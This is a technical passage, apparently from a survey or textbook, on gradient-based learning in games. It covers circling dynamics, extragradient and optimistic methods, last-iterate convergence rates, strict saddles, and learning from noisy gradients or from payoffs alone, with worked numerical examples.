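The convergence proofs so far rely on a pull towards equilibrium that outweighs the overshoot of each step. In some monotone games this pull is missing or too weak, and players who follow their gradients circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Small changes to the update fix this. In non-monotone games, players may also settle at a profile that is not an equilibrium, and the available fixes are much weaker.

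### Circling

Suppose two players each choose an action between 0 and 2, with payoffs

u_1(x) = −(x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 1) and u_2(x) = −u_1(x).

Player 1 gains when the actions lie on opposite sides of 1, and player 2 gains when they lie on the same side. The only equilibrium is (1, 1). Write y = x − (1, 1) for the deviation from it. The joint gradient is v = (−y_2, y_1), which is y turned by 90 degrees, so the players move at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. By Pythagoras, a step that stays inside the square gives

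‖y⁺‖² = (1 + γ²)‖y‖².

Each step of constant size γ therefore multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(1 + γ²). With γ = 0.1, the players complete a loop in about 63 rounds, and their distance doubles about every 139 rounds. Once they hit the boundary, projection sets an action to 0 or 2, so they are at least 1 away from equilibrium. Steps inside the square only increase the distance, so from then on they circle at a distance of 1 or slightly more.

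Smaller steps slow the drift but cannot reverse it. Lotidis and colleagues point out that in continuous time the players of such a game circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. They call a game null-monotone if ⟨w, d⟩ = 0 for every pair of profiles, as it is here. Their comparison game, with payoffs x_2²/2 − x_1²/2 and its negative, is also zero-sum, but its players converge geometrically, so zero-sum payoffs alone do not cause the drift.

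The time average behaves much better. For a fixed profile p, the term ⟨v(x), x − p⟩ in the inequality for the mirror step is linear in x in this game, so its average over n rounds equals its value at the average profile x̄. Summing the inequality and choosing the worst corner of the square as p gives

|x̄_1 − 1| + |x̄_2 − 1| ≤ 4/(γn) + γ.

With γ = 2/√n, the right-hand side is 4/√n. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for zero-sum games on a network, in which every pair of neighbours plays a finite game. The players' total gain from deviating at the average profile equals their total regret divided by the number of rounds.

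### A strictly monotone game whose equilibrium repels

Now subtract (x_i − 1)⁴/4 from each player's payoff. The joint gradient becomes

v = (−y_2 − y_1³, y_1 − y_2³).

The cubes pull each action back towards 1. The game is the earlier example of a strictly monotone game that is not cocoercive, with the actions shifted and the players swapped, so the guarantee for constant steps does not cover it.

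In fact, constant steps fail however small they are. Let r be the distance to equilibrium. Ignoring smaller terms, one step changes r² by

γ²r² − 2γ(y_1⁴ + y_2⁴).

The first term is the overshoot from the rotation and the second is the pull. Very close to equilibrium, the fourth powers are negligible and the distance grows. Further out, the pull wins. In between, the players settle into an orbit. Over a full circle of radius r, y_1⁴ + y_2⁴ averages 3r⁴/4, so the two effects balance when γ²r² = (3/2)γr⁴, or

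r = √(2γ/3).

For γ = 0.05, the orbit's radius is about 0.18. Players who start 0.01 from equilibrium drift outwards for more than 2,000 rounds before they reach it. Each step on the orbit is only about 0.009 long, so a program that stops when the steps are short could wrongly report convergence.

Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the radius. If the steps shrink to zero, so does the orbit, and the theorem for shrinking steps guarantees that the players reach the equilibrium as long as the step sizes add up to infinity. This may take a long time. With γ_n = 0.5/√n, the same balance of terms predicts a distance of about n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. In the original game without the fourth powers, shrinking steps do not help, because nothing pulls the players toward the equilibrium to counter the overshoot.

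### Looking ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses two gradients per round. The players compute a trial profile z with a plain step, then go back to x and step along the gradient they found at z:

z = projection of x + γv(x),
x⁺ = projection of x + γv(z).

In the circling game with γ = 0.5, the gradient at the starting point (1.5, 1) is (0, 0.5), so the trial profile is (1.5, 1.25), which is further from equilibrium. The gradient at the trial profile is (−0.25, 0.5), which has turned slightly inwards. Applying this gradient from the starting point gives (1.375, 1.25) and reduces the distance to equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.45. In this game, each round multiplies the squared distance by 1 − γ² + γ⁴, which is below 1 for every γ below 1.

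Popov's method of 1980, now usually called the optimistic gradient method, saves the extra gradient by reusing the one from the previous round. The players keep a base profile x_t but play z_t:

z_t = projection of x_t + γv(z_{t−1}),
x_{t+1} = projection of x_t + γv(z_t).

Without constraints, this simplifies to z_{t+1} = z_t + 2γv(z_t) − γv(z_{t−1}). The players take a plain step and add a correction for the latest change in the gradient. In the circling game with γ = 0.25, the plain step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1.031 per round, extragradient by 0.970, and the optimistic method by 0.966 in the long run.

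Both methods also converge in the game with fourth powers. On that square the Lipschitz constant L is about 3.3, so extragradient can use constant steps up to about 0.3 and the optimistic method up to about 0.15.

For a program that can evaluate gradients anywhere, the choice between extragradient and the optimistic method mostly affects the amount of computation. The choice matters more for competing firms, because a firm using extragradient would have to produce the trial output to observe the gradient there. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, cite a proof that a player using extragradient can have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. With suitable step sizes, the optimistic method keeps regret to order √T even against hostile rivals.

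These results apply to projection steps. With an entropy regularizer, the last iterate of the optimistic method still converges in zero-sum finite games, but Cai and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

### How fast the last iterate converges

Rates for monotone games usually concern an error measure instead of the distance to equilibrium, and papers use different measures:

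- The *gap* is the largest value of ⟨v(x), x' − x⟩ over all allowed profiles x'. In a concave game, it is at least the sum of what the players could gain by deviating. Unlike the gap in the previous section, it doesn't require knowing x⋆.
- The *natural residual* is the residual for a step size of 1.
- The *tangent residual* is the length of the joint gradient after removing the part that pushes against the boundary.

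In the three-firm market, the joint gradient at equilibrium has length 8/3, because firm 3 would reduce its output if it could. The tangent residual is zero, since that part of the gradient only pushes against the boundary. But if firm 3 produces 0.001 units, the tangent residual jumps to about 2.67, while the natural residual is only about 0.002. So a large tangent residual does not mean the players are far from equilibrium, although a small one guarantees a small gap on a bounded set.

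Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved that both methods converge at a rate of 1/√T in all three measures. The game must be monotone with a Lipschitz joint gradient, and γ must be below 1/L for extragradient or 1/(2L) for the optimistic method. For extragradient, with r_0 the initial distance to equilibrium, the tangent residual after T rounds is at most

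3r_0/(γ√(1 − γ²L²) √T).

The hard part was finding a quantity that never rises during the run. The tangent residual never rises under extragradient, while the natural residual and the gap can both rise, even in games as simple as the circling one. Cai and colleagues first proved this using a computer to find an identity between polynomials in 27 variables, and later simplified the proof. For the optimistic method, they had to add a correction term, which they also found by computer.

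Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, independently proved a convergence rate for the optimistic method. With γ = 1/(4L), the squared length of the last step is of order 1/N after N rounds. Without constraints, they use γ = 1/(3L) and bound the squared length of the joint gradient at the same rate. Because these lengths are squared, the rate is equivalent to 1/√T for the lengths themselves. They also bound a version of the gap by order 1/√N.

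The rate of 1/√T is the best possible for these two methods over all monotone games with a given L, but they converge faster in many of these games. Both converge geometrically in the circling game, and the 2022 paper by Cai and colleagues cites a proof that the optimistic method does so in every zero-sum finite game, although the factor by which the error shrinks at each step may be extremely close to 1.

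### Penalties and anchors

A different remedy is to add the missing pull directly. If each player's payoff loses εx_i²/2, any monotone game becomes strongly monotone with m = ε, and the plain step converges if γ is small enough. But it converges to the equilibrium of the modified game. In the circling game this is

x_1 = (1 + ε)/(1 + ε²), x_2 = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε²),

which is about 1.4ε away from (1, 1). For ε = 0.1, the plain step with its best constant step size needs 1,389 rounds to reduce the distance to the modified equilibrium a thousandfold, and the remaining bias is 0.14. For ε = 0.01 the bias is 0.014, but the same reduction takes about 138,000 rounds.

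Better-suited methods need fewer rounds when the penalty is small. Cai and colleagues (2025) report that in zero-sum finite games, on the order of log(1/ε)/ε rounds are enough to find a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. But the players must choose the penalty in advance for a planned number of rounds, and the guarantee covers only the final round. If the penalty shrinks during play, the guarantee covers every round, but the proven rate slows to about T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds played.

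Cai and Zheng avoid this loss by combining a shrinking penalty with the optimistic method. In round t, both of the method's steps include the extra term

(x_1 − x_t)/(t + 1),

where x_1 here means the starting profile. This anchoring acts like a quadratic penalty centred on the starting profile, with strength 1/(γ(t + 1)). If it faded more slowly, the players' regret would suffer, and if it faded faster, convergence could be slower. The last iterate has a tangent residual of at most 55D/(γT), where D is the diameter of the set of profiles, and its gap is at most D times as large. No method that uses only gradients can improve on the order 1/T for all monotone games.

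Cai and Zheng compare the methods as follows. The rates refer to the gap of the last iterate.

| Method | Gradients per round | Rate in monotone games | No regret against any rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step | 1 | None | Yes |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/√T | No |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1/√T | Yes |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 1/T | No |
| Anchored optimistic | 1 | 1/T | Yes |

The anchored method has the faster rate but is not always the better choice. With Cai and Zheng's step size of 1/(3L), their bound on the tangent residual is 165LD/T, while the best bound for extragradient is 6Lr_0/√T. The anchored bound is smaller only after about 750 rounds at the earliest. Gorbunov and colleagues add that simple methods automatically speed up on easy games, while anchored ones need tuning. For example, in the circling game with γ = 0.25, the anchor still keeps the players at about 0.4% of their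 initial distance after 1,000 rounds, while the optimistic method without an anchor has reduced that distance to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its initial value.

Players can also make the average itself the last iterate. Cai and colleagues (2025) do this for games in which each payoff is linear in the player's own action and in the rivals' joint action. Gradients are then linear too, so players can play their running averages x̄_t and still recover the gradient at the underlying profile x_t:

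v(x_t) = t v(x̄_t) − (t − 1) v(x̄_{t−1}).

In zero-sum finite games with d actions per player, this gives a last-iterate rate of order (log d)/T. It doesn't work for the game with fourth powers, whose gradients are not linear. It also multiplies any error in the observed gradients by about t.

### Discounting and second-order dynamics

The discounted, continuous-time mirror descent of the previous section works like a permanent penalty and has the same kind of bias. Gao and Pavel (2019) proved in *Continuous-time Discounted Mirror-Descent Dynamics in Monotone Concave Games* that it converges in monotone games that are not strictly monotone. It can also converge in hypo-monotone games, where ⟨w, d⟩ may be positive but is at most μ‖d‖² for some μ, if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh μ.

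Whoever designs a penalty this strong can in effect choose the equilibrium. In the earlier game of two partners with payoffs 3x_1x_2 − x_i²/2, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, and μ = 2. Subtracting 2.5x_i²/2 from each payoff makes the game strongly monotone and leaves (0, 0), where both partners earn nothing, as the only equilibrium. If the penalty is 2.5(x_i − 1)²/2 instead, the only equilibrium is (1, 1), where each partner earns 2.5 in the original game.

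Gao and Pavel (2021), in *Second-Order Mirror Descent*, remove the bias by giving each player a second variable, as momentum methods do in optimisation. Their continuous-time dynamics converge to the exact equilibrium without averaging or discounting, even if the pull towards equilibrium is only non-negative. Gao and Pavel object to averaging because players would have to combine their averages to recover the equilibrium, and because it can fail outside zero-sum games.

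A simple system shows how a second variable can help. Let each player feel a pull towards a reference point r_i that itself follows the player's action:

dx/dt = v(x) − (x − r), dr/dt = x − r.

At equilibrium x = r, so the pull vanishes and causes no bias. But while the players circle, r lags behind x, and the pull towards r slows them down. In the circling game, the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks like exp(−0.13t).

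### Non-monotone games

Without monotonicity, a game may have several equilibria, and the starting point can determine which one the players reach. Some equilibria are almost impossible to reach. If the two partners start at efforts of 0.1 with γ = 0.1, both efforts grow by 20% each round and reach 1 in round 13. The players reach the equilibrium (0, 0) only if they start there. If efforts could be any real numbers, (0, 0) would be the game's only equilibrium, but the players would still move away from it for almost every starting point.

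Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, proved this in general for unconstrained games. An equilibrium is a strict saddle if the Jacobian J of the joint gradient there has some eigenvalues with positive real part, some with negative real part, and none with real part zero. If every player's step size is below 1/L, the set of starting points that lead to a strict saddle has measure zero, so a random start avoids it with probability one. Even a game with a potential can have an equilibrium that is a strict saddle, as the partners' game shows. In many randomly generated dynamic games with quadratic costs, the global equilibrium was a strict saddle.

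The method can also stop at a local equilibrium, where no player gains from a small deviation but someone might gain from a large one. For example, the earlier player with payoff x² − x stays at 0 although 3 is best. Gradients cannot reveal this, so one has to check each player's payoff over the whole action set.

Players can even converge to a profile that is not a local equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of zero-sum examples, including

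u_2(x) = x_1² + 2x_1x_2 + x_2²/2 and u_1(x) = −u_2(x).

The gradients are v_1 = −2x_1 − 2x_2 and v_2 = 2x_1 + x_2, and both are zero at (0, 0). This point is not an equilibrium, because if player 1 stays at 0, player 2 earns x_2²/2, which makes 0 player 2's worst action. Yet for γ below 0.5, gradient play converges to (0, 0) from nearby. If player 2 moves up to a small δ, player 1 responds by moving towards −δ. Player 2's gradient at (−δ, δ) is −2δ + δ = −δ, which moves player 2 back towards 0. If both actions must lie between −1 and 1, the game has no pure equilibrium, because player 2 always prefers an endpoint and player 1 then prefers the opposite one.

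Mazumdar and colleagues show that such false attractors cannot occur in games with a potential. The Jacobian is symmetric in these games, so if all its eigenvalues are negative, each player's payoff also curves downwards in that player's own action.

Gradient play need not converge. Mazumdar and colleagues note that two well-known systems from physics, the Van der Pol oscillator and the Lorenz system, are the gradient dynamics of games with two and three players. The players end up in a cycle in the two-player game and move chaotically in the three-player game.

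### What the eigenvalues prove

Near a profile where the joint gradient is zero and no constraint binds, one step multiplies a small deviation by approximately I + γJ. An eigenvalue λ of J becomes 1 + γλ, with squared modulus

1 + 2γ Re(λ) + γ²|λ|².

If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the players converge from nearby starting points as long as the step size is below −2Re(λ)/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ. If any nonzero eigenvalue has a real part of zero or more, every constant step size moves the players away in some direction.

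| Game and profile | Eigenvalues of J | Step-size limit | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot market of firms 1 and 2, at equilibrium | −1, −3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Circling game, with or without fourth powers, at (1, 1) | ±i | None | Yes |
| Partners with unlimited efforts, at (0, 0) | 2, −4 | None | Yes |
| Zero-sum game above, at (0, 0) | −0.5 ± 1.32i | 0.5 | No |

The eigenvalues therefore determine whether a profile attracts, but not whether it is an equilibrium. Checking that requires each player's second derivative with respect to their own action, which is a diagonal entry of J when actions have one component. If v = 0 and these derivatives are all negative, the profile is at least a local equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues show that in a two-player zero-sum game, every such profile attracts gradient play with small enough steps.

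With two players and one action component each, changing the players' relative step sizes can also reveal a false attractor. In the last game of the table, (0, 0) repels when player 2's steps are more than twice as long as player 1's. By contrast, a local equilibrium with negative second derivatives that attracts under small equal steps still attracts under any other ratio of step sizes, if the steps are small enough.

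If an action is at its limit and its gradient strictly pushes it outward, as firm 3's does in the three-firm market, projection holds the action there. The eigenvalue test then applies only to the remaining actions.

### Non-monotone games over shares and probabilities

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (Tatarenko and Etesami, 2025) studies games where each player divides one unit among several options and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own shares. Two-player finite games with mixed strategies are a special case in which the shares are probabilities. Even approximating an equilibrium of these two-player games is PPAD-hard, so researchers do not expect any algorithm to do it efficiently in every case.

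One approach adds τ times the entropy −Σ x log x to each player's payoff. Every equilibrium of the modified game then has strictly positive shares, so each player's gradient, adjusted for the fixed total, is zero there. If τ is at most ε/log k, where k is the largest number of options any player has, no player can gain more than ε in the original game by deviating from such an equilibrium.

If the players tried to make every gradient component zero by minimising the sum of the squared components, they could stop at a stationary point where the sum is not zero. Tatarenko and Etesami therefore treat each squared component as a separate objective. For small enough τ, the profiles that are stationary for all of these objectives are exactly the equilibria of the modified game.

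They turn this into two heuristics in which players exchange estimates with their neighbours. One is a projected gradient method on the sum of squares. It converges to a stationary point of the sum, and the players restart from a random profile if the gradients there are not close to zero. The other repeatedly applies smoothed best responses. It may not converge, but if it does, the limit is an approximate equilibrium.

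In their test case, two cars meet at a junction without signals. If both go, each gets −6. If only one goes, it gets 1 and the other gets −4. If both stop, each gets 0. Both heuristics came close to the mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability 1/3. The plain step would almost never find it. With x_i as the probability that car i goes, the gradients are 1 − 3x_2 and 1 − 3x_1, and the eigenvalues of J are 3 and −3, so the mixed equilibrium is a strict saddle. Any initial difference between x_1 and x_2 grows until the car that was more likely to go always goes and the other always stops, which is also an equilibrium.

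## Learning from noisy gradients or from payoffs alone

Players who observe their gradients with random errors can still reach the equilibrium if their steps shrink, but more slowly than with exact gradients. Players who observe only their payoffs have to estimate their gradients by varying their actions, and smaller variations give noisier estimates, so learning from payoffs is much slower still.

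### Shrinking steps

Suppose that in round n the players observe v̂_n = v(X_n) + U_n, where the error U_n has mean zero given the history of play and the expected square of ‖v̂_n‖ is at most V². Let A_n be the expected squared distance from equilibrium. In a strongly monotone game, the inequality for the mirror step gives, for projection,

A_{n+1} ≤ (1 − 2mγ_n)A_n + γ_n²V².

The error has zero mean, so it drops out of the term linear in the step size, but its variance contributes to V².

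To turn this into a rate, Bravo and colleagues use a lemma often attributed to Kai Lai Chung (1954). If

A_{n+1} ≤ (1 − P/n)A_n + Q/n^{1+q} with P > q > 0,

then for large n, A_n is at most about Q/((P − q)n^q). With steps γ_n = γ/n, we have P = 2mγ, Q = γ²V² and q = 1, so

A_n ≤ γ²V²/((2mγ − 1)n), approximately, if γ > 1/(2m).

The expected squared distance is therefore of order 1/n. The bound is smallest at γ = 1/m, where it equals V²/(m²n). (Bravo and colleagues write the modulus as β/2, so their condition on γ reads γ > 1/β.)

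The scale of the shrinking steps affects how fast the action converges. For a single player with payoff −x²/2 and errors of variance 1, steps of 1/n make the action after n rounds exactly the average of the n errors, so its expected square is 1/n. With steps of 0.25/n, which violate the condition on γ, the expected square falls only as fast as 1/√n.

Strictly monotone games have no such rate, but players still converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 if the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Mertikopoulos and Staudigl (2021), in *Equilibrium tracking and convergence in dynamic games*, prove this as part of a more general theorem. The second condition limits the total variance the errors can add. Steps of 1/n^p satisfy both conditions when 1/2 < p ≤ 1, whereas with exact gradients any p between 0 and 1 is enough.

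These results assume that the errors have bounded variance, which is doubtful when actions have no upper limit. Chandak and colleagues therefore allow the variance to grow with the actions in cocoercive games. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses strongly monotone games in which the errors have infinite variance or remain correlated over long periods. In the single-player example, suppose the probability of an error larger than s falls only like s^(−1.5). The average of n errors then shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). If the probability falls only like 1/s, averaging does not help.

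### Constant steps

With constant steps, each new error moves the players by about as much as the last one, so play does not settle. If the joint gradient has Lipschitz constant L and the errors have total variance σ², the contraction argument for exact gradients gives

A_{n+1} ≤ (1 − 2γm + γ²L²)A_n + γ²σ².

For γ below 2m/L², the expected squared distance therefore levels off at no more than γσ²/(2m − γL²). A smaller step brings the players closer to equilibrium in the long run but also slows their approach. In the market of firms 1 and 2 alone, with independent errors of variance 1 in each firm's gradient, we can calculate both effects exactly:

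| Step size | Root-mean-square distance in the long run | Rounds to halve the slowest part of the initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 34 |

Lotidis and colleagues prove a general version of this for dual averaging in strongly monotone games. They define a radius r_σ that is proportional to √γ and increases with the noise. From a starting point further than r from equilibrium, where r > r_σ, the expected number of rounds before the players first come within r is at most

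F_0/(mγ(r² − r_σ²)),

where F_0 is the Fenchel coupling at the start. If the equilibrium lies in the interior of the action sets and the errors can take any value, the players' actions also have a unique long-run distribution. At least a share 1 − r_σ²/r² of all rounds is then within distance r, provided that the ball of radius r also fits inside the action sets. For r = 3r_σ, this is at least eight rounds in nine. The players may still wander far away, and they do so again and again, but they always return.

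The radius is larger than necessary when the errors are small. One of its terms does not depend on the noise, so the radius stays positive even with exact gradients, although small constant steps then converge to the equilibrium itself.

In null-monotone games, no pull toward equilibrium offsets the errors. In the circling game with unbounded actions, a step of size γ changes the expected squared distance from r² to (1 + γ²)r² + γ²σ². The γ²r² term is the overshoot that occurs even with exact gradients, and the γ²σ² term comes from the noise. Lotidis and colleagues show that noise alone is enough to cause the drift by studying the same game in continuous time, where exact gradients cause none. With noise, the expected squared distance grows linearly with time, and the expected time for the players to get closer to the equilibrium than they started is infinite. For discrete steps, they prove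 that the expected Fenchel coupling grows without limit in every null-monotone game if the regularizer behaves like the squared norm on unbounded action sets. The same happens with shrinking steps whose squares sum to infinity.

Their simulations use entropy on bounded sets. In a strongly monotone game on the unit square, they ran 100,000 trials of 100 rounds for each combination of two step sizes (0.1 and 0.5) and two noise levels. The final actions clustered around the equilibrium, more tightly for smaller steps and less noise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2. Most trials instead ended near the corners, where each player chooses one side almost all the time.

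Lotidis and colleagues note that constant steps are still common in practice because they are easy to tune and quickly reach the neighbourhood of an equilibrium, while shrinking steps can make progress very slow. For a program that only needs to find the equilibrium, a reasonable compromise is to use constant steps until the distance stops falling and then shrink them like 1/n.

### Delayed gradients and changing games

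Gradients may also arrive late. In *Multi-Agent Online Learning with Imperfect Information*, by Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, each player adds up the gradients that arrive in a round, in any order and without knowing which rounds they came from. Dual averaging still converges with probability 1 in variationally stable games under the two step-size conditions above, if the delays are bounded and each round's gradients reach all players at the same time. This works because players with small steps barely move while a gradient is on its way, so an old gradient is nearly as good as a new one. For players with different delays, the paper proposes a variant that reuses old gradients in rounds when none arrive. This variant converges even if the delays grow faster than the number of rounds.

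In the market of firms 1 and 2, a delay of one round halves the largest constant step size at which the method converges near the equilibrium, from 2/3 to 1/3.

The game may also change, for example because demand shifts. Mertikopoulos and Staudigl show that if the gradients approach those of a strictly monotone game quickly enough, the players converge to that game's equilibrium. If a strongly monotone game keeps changing, the players can at best follow its equilibrium. Suppose the total distance that the equilibrium moves in T rounds is of order T^r, with r below 1. With unbiased gradients and steps of order t^(−(1−r)/3), the players' average squared distance from the current equilibrium over T rounds is of order T^(−(1−r)/3). These steps shrink more slowly than 1/t because players whose steps have become tiny cannot follow a moving equilibrium. The guarantee requires a regularizer with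 bounded gradients, which rules out entropy.

### Why two measurements are not enough

A firm could estimate its gradient well from two payoffs if its rivals kept their output fixed. If firms 2 and 3 each produce one unit, firm 1 earns x(7 − x) from producing x units. Producing 1.5 units in one round and 0.5 in the next would earn it 8.25 and then 3.25. Dividing the difference in profit, 5, by the difference in output, 1, gives an estimate of 5, which is exactly the gradient at one unit.

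But the rivals are experimenting too. Suppose all three firms produce 1 + δ in odd rounds and 1 − δ in even rounds. Firm 1's estimate is then 3 instead of 5, however small δ is, because it measures how the firm's profit changes when the whole industry expands, including the loss from its rivals' extra output. If identical firms all acted on such estimates, their total output would settle at what a monopolist would produce rather than at the Nash equilibrium level.

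Bravo and colleagues conclude that estimates based on several queries do not carry over to games in general, because other players' queries may change a player's payoff function before that player makes a second query. Players could take turns experimenting while the others hold still, but they would have to coordinate. Bravo and colleagues do mention a method by Sebastian Bervoets, Mario Bravo and Mathieu Faure that uses two-point estimates and converges in two classes of games with one-dimensional actions.

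### A gradient from a single payoff

Bravo and colleagues instead use a single payoff per round, following earlier work by James Spall and by Abraham Flaxman and colleagues. The player picks a pivot x_i, the action at which they want to know the gradient, and a query radius δ. They draw a random direction z_i of length 1, play x_i + δz_i, observe the payoff û_i and form the estimate

v̂_i = (d_i/δ) û_i z_i,

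where d_i is the number of components in the player's action. If the payoff is high, the estimate points strongly in the direction the player happened to try. If it is low, the estimate points only weakly in that direction.

This works on average because, when δ is small, the payoff is about u_i(x) + δ⟨v_i(x), z_i⟩. Multiplying by z_i and averaging over all directions removes the first term, since z_i and −z_i are equally likely. The second term becomes (δ/d_i)v_i(x), since the squared component of a random unit vector in d_i dimensions averages 1/d_i. The factor d_i/δ turns this into v_i(x).

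The other players also perturb their actions, but in directions independent of z_i, so to first order their effect on û_i averages out when multiplied by z_i. Random experiments therefore avoid the error made by the three firms that expanded and contracted together.

For larger δ, the mean of the estimate is the gradient of a smoothed payoff, which averages u_i over the player's own actions within distance δ and over the rivals' perturbations. If the gradients are Lipschitz, this mean differs from v_i(x) by at most order δ. But the estimate itself is of order 1/δ because it contains the whole payoff divided by δ, so a smaller δ reduces the bias but increases the variance.

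### The safety ball

A player near the edge of the action set cannot experiment in every direction. A firm that produces nothing, for example, cannot try producing less. Each player therefore chooses in advance a ball inside their action set, with centre p_i and radius r_i. Instead of x_i + δz_i, they play

x̂_i = x_i + δw_i, with w_i = z_i − (x_i − p_i)/r_i.

The correction moves the pivot slightly towards the centre of the ball before the player adds the perturbation. Rearranging gives

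x̂_i = (1 − δ/r_i)x_i + (δ/r_i)(p_i + r_i z_i).

Both x_i and p_i + r_i z_i are allowed actions, the latter because it lies on the surface of the ball. If δ is less than r_i, the query lies between these two points, so it is also allowed because the action set is convex.

For a firm with a capacity of 5 units, the largest ball inside the action set has centre 2.5 and radius 2.5. With δ = 0.5, a firm with a pivot of 0 plays 0 or 1, and a firm with a pivot of 5 plays 4 or 5. If a bidder must spend a budget in full, the action set contains no ball of full dimension, so the bidder draws directions that leave total spending unchanged and uses a ball within the set of bids that spend the full budget.

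Experimenting lowers payoffs, especially for players who would be idle at equilibrium. When firms 1 and 2 produce their equilibrium outputs, firm 3 loses 11/3 whenever it produces one unit. With a pivot of 0 and δ = 0.5, firm 3 produces one unit in half of all rounds, so it loses about 1.83 per round on average. The loss disappears only as δ shrinks.

### The algorithm line by line

Before play starts, each player needs a sequence of step sizes γ_n, a sequence of query radii δ_n and a safety ball with centre p and radius r. Bravo and colleagues' Algorithm 1 then has nine lines, which every player follows at the same time:

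1. Choose a starting pivot X where the regularizer has a gradient. Projection allows any action, while entropy requires every quantity to be positive.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 8 in each round n = 1, 2, and so on.
3. Draw Z uniformly from the unit sphere. If the action has one component, Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
4. Set W = Z − (X − p)/r.
5. Play X̂ = X + δ_n W.
6. Observe the payoff û = u(X̂), which also depends on what the others played.
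7. Estimate the gradient as v̂ = (d/δ_n) û Z.
8. Replace the pivot X with P_X(γ_n v̂), the mirror step from X along the estimate.
9. End the loop.

Two details are easy to get wrong when implementing the algorithm. Line 7 uses the random direction Z, not the corrected direction W. Line 8 starts from the pivot X, not the action X̂ that the player just played.

### One round for firm 1

Suppose firm 1 has a capacity of 5, a pivot of 1 and a query radius of 0.5, and its rivals each produce one unit. The correction in line 4 is −(1 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, so W is 1.6 or −0.4, and the firm plays 1.8 or 0.8 respectively.

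| Z | Output | Profit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 9.36 | 18.72 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 4.96 | −9.92 |

The mean of the two estimates is 4.4, while the true gradient at the pivot is 5. This bias comes from the safety ball, which moves the centre of the experiment from 1 to 1.3, where the gradient is 4.4. Smoothing adds no bias here because profit is quadratic. If the rivals also experiment around pivots of 1 with the same capacity and radius, their average output rises to 1.3 each and the mean estimate falls to 3.8. Using W instead of Z in line 7 would give a mean of about 13.

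The bias is small compared with the spread. Either estimate is 14.32 from the mean, and the estimate has the wrong sign with probability 1/2. With the step size of 0.2 that worked well for exact gradients, the firm's next pivot would be either 4.74, close to its capacity, or 0, whereas the exact gradient would give 2.

A smaller radius makes the spread much worse:

| Query radius | Possible outputs | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
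|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 or 0.8 | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.08 or 0.98 | 4.94 | 123 |
| 0.005 | 1.008 or 0.998 | 4.994 | 1,203 |

The spread of the estimates depends mainly on the level of the payoff, which does not affect the gradient. If firm 1 also paid a fixed cost of 6, its estimates would be 6.72 and 2.08, with the same mean of 4.4 but a standard deviation of only 2.32. The equilibrium would be the same, because a fixed cost does not change any firm's best response.

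### When play converges

Bravo and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that the actions the players actually play converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if the step sizes and query radii satisfy four conditions:

- **γ_n and δ_n tend to zero.** Shrinking steps reduce the effect of each noisy estimate. Shrinking radii remove the bias, and also the perturbation that separates the played actions from the pivots.
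- **The sum of γ_n is infinite.** Otherwise the players could stop before they reach the equilibrium.
- **The sum of γ_n δ_n is finite.** The bias in round n is of order δ_n and enters the update with weight γ_n, so this limits the total bias.
- **The sum of γ_n²/δ_n² is finite.** This limits the total variance, since the squared estimates are of order 1/δ_n².

The proof uses the same energy as for exact gradients. With B and V constants that depend on the game, the expected divergence from equilibrium after round n is at most

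D_n + Bγ_n δ_n + V²γ_n²/(2Kδ_n²).

The last two conditions keep the sum of these increases finite, so the pull towards equilibrium, which this bound omits, eventually outweighs them.

For step sizes γ_n = γ/n^p and radii δ_n = δ/n^q with p at most 1, the conditions reduce to p + q > 1 and p − q > 1/2. The radius must shrink fast enough to remove the bias but slowly enough for the step sizes to control the variance. With p = 1, any q between 0 and 1/2 works. With p = 0.8, q must be between 0.2 and 0.3, and with p at or below 3/4, no q works.

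The theorem also makes assumptions about the game:

- The action sets are convex and compact, and each contains a ball. Compactness keeps the payoffs bounded, and with them the estimates.
- Each payoff is concave in the player's own action, and the gradients are Lipschitz. This keeps the bias of order δ.
- The game is strictly monotone, or at least satisfies Rosen's condition with unequal weights.

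A Cournot market with capacity limits meets all three conditions, as does a Kelly auction with a positive entry barrier. The contest without a barrier does not, because its gradients grow without bound as effort approaches zero. The regularizer must also satisfy Bregman reciprocity, and the players must draw their directions independently and update in the same rounds. Bravo and colleagues leave open whether players can update at different times.

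The circling game and two-player zero-sum finite games fail the third condition, but other algorithms can learn from payoffs alone in these games. According to results cited in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), the best possible last-iterate rate in the finite games is t^(−1/3) in expectation, measured by the players' total gain from deviating.

Mertikopoulos and Staudigl prove convergence under the same conditions on p and q for a version that perturbs only one randomly chosen component of the action at a time. Their theorem also covers games that stabilize over time, but it requires a regularizer with bounded gradients.

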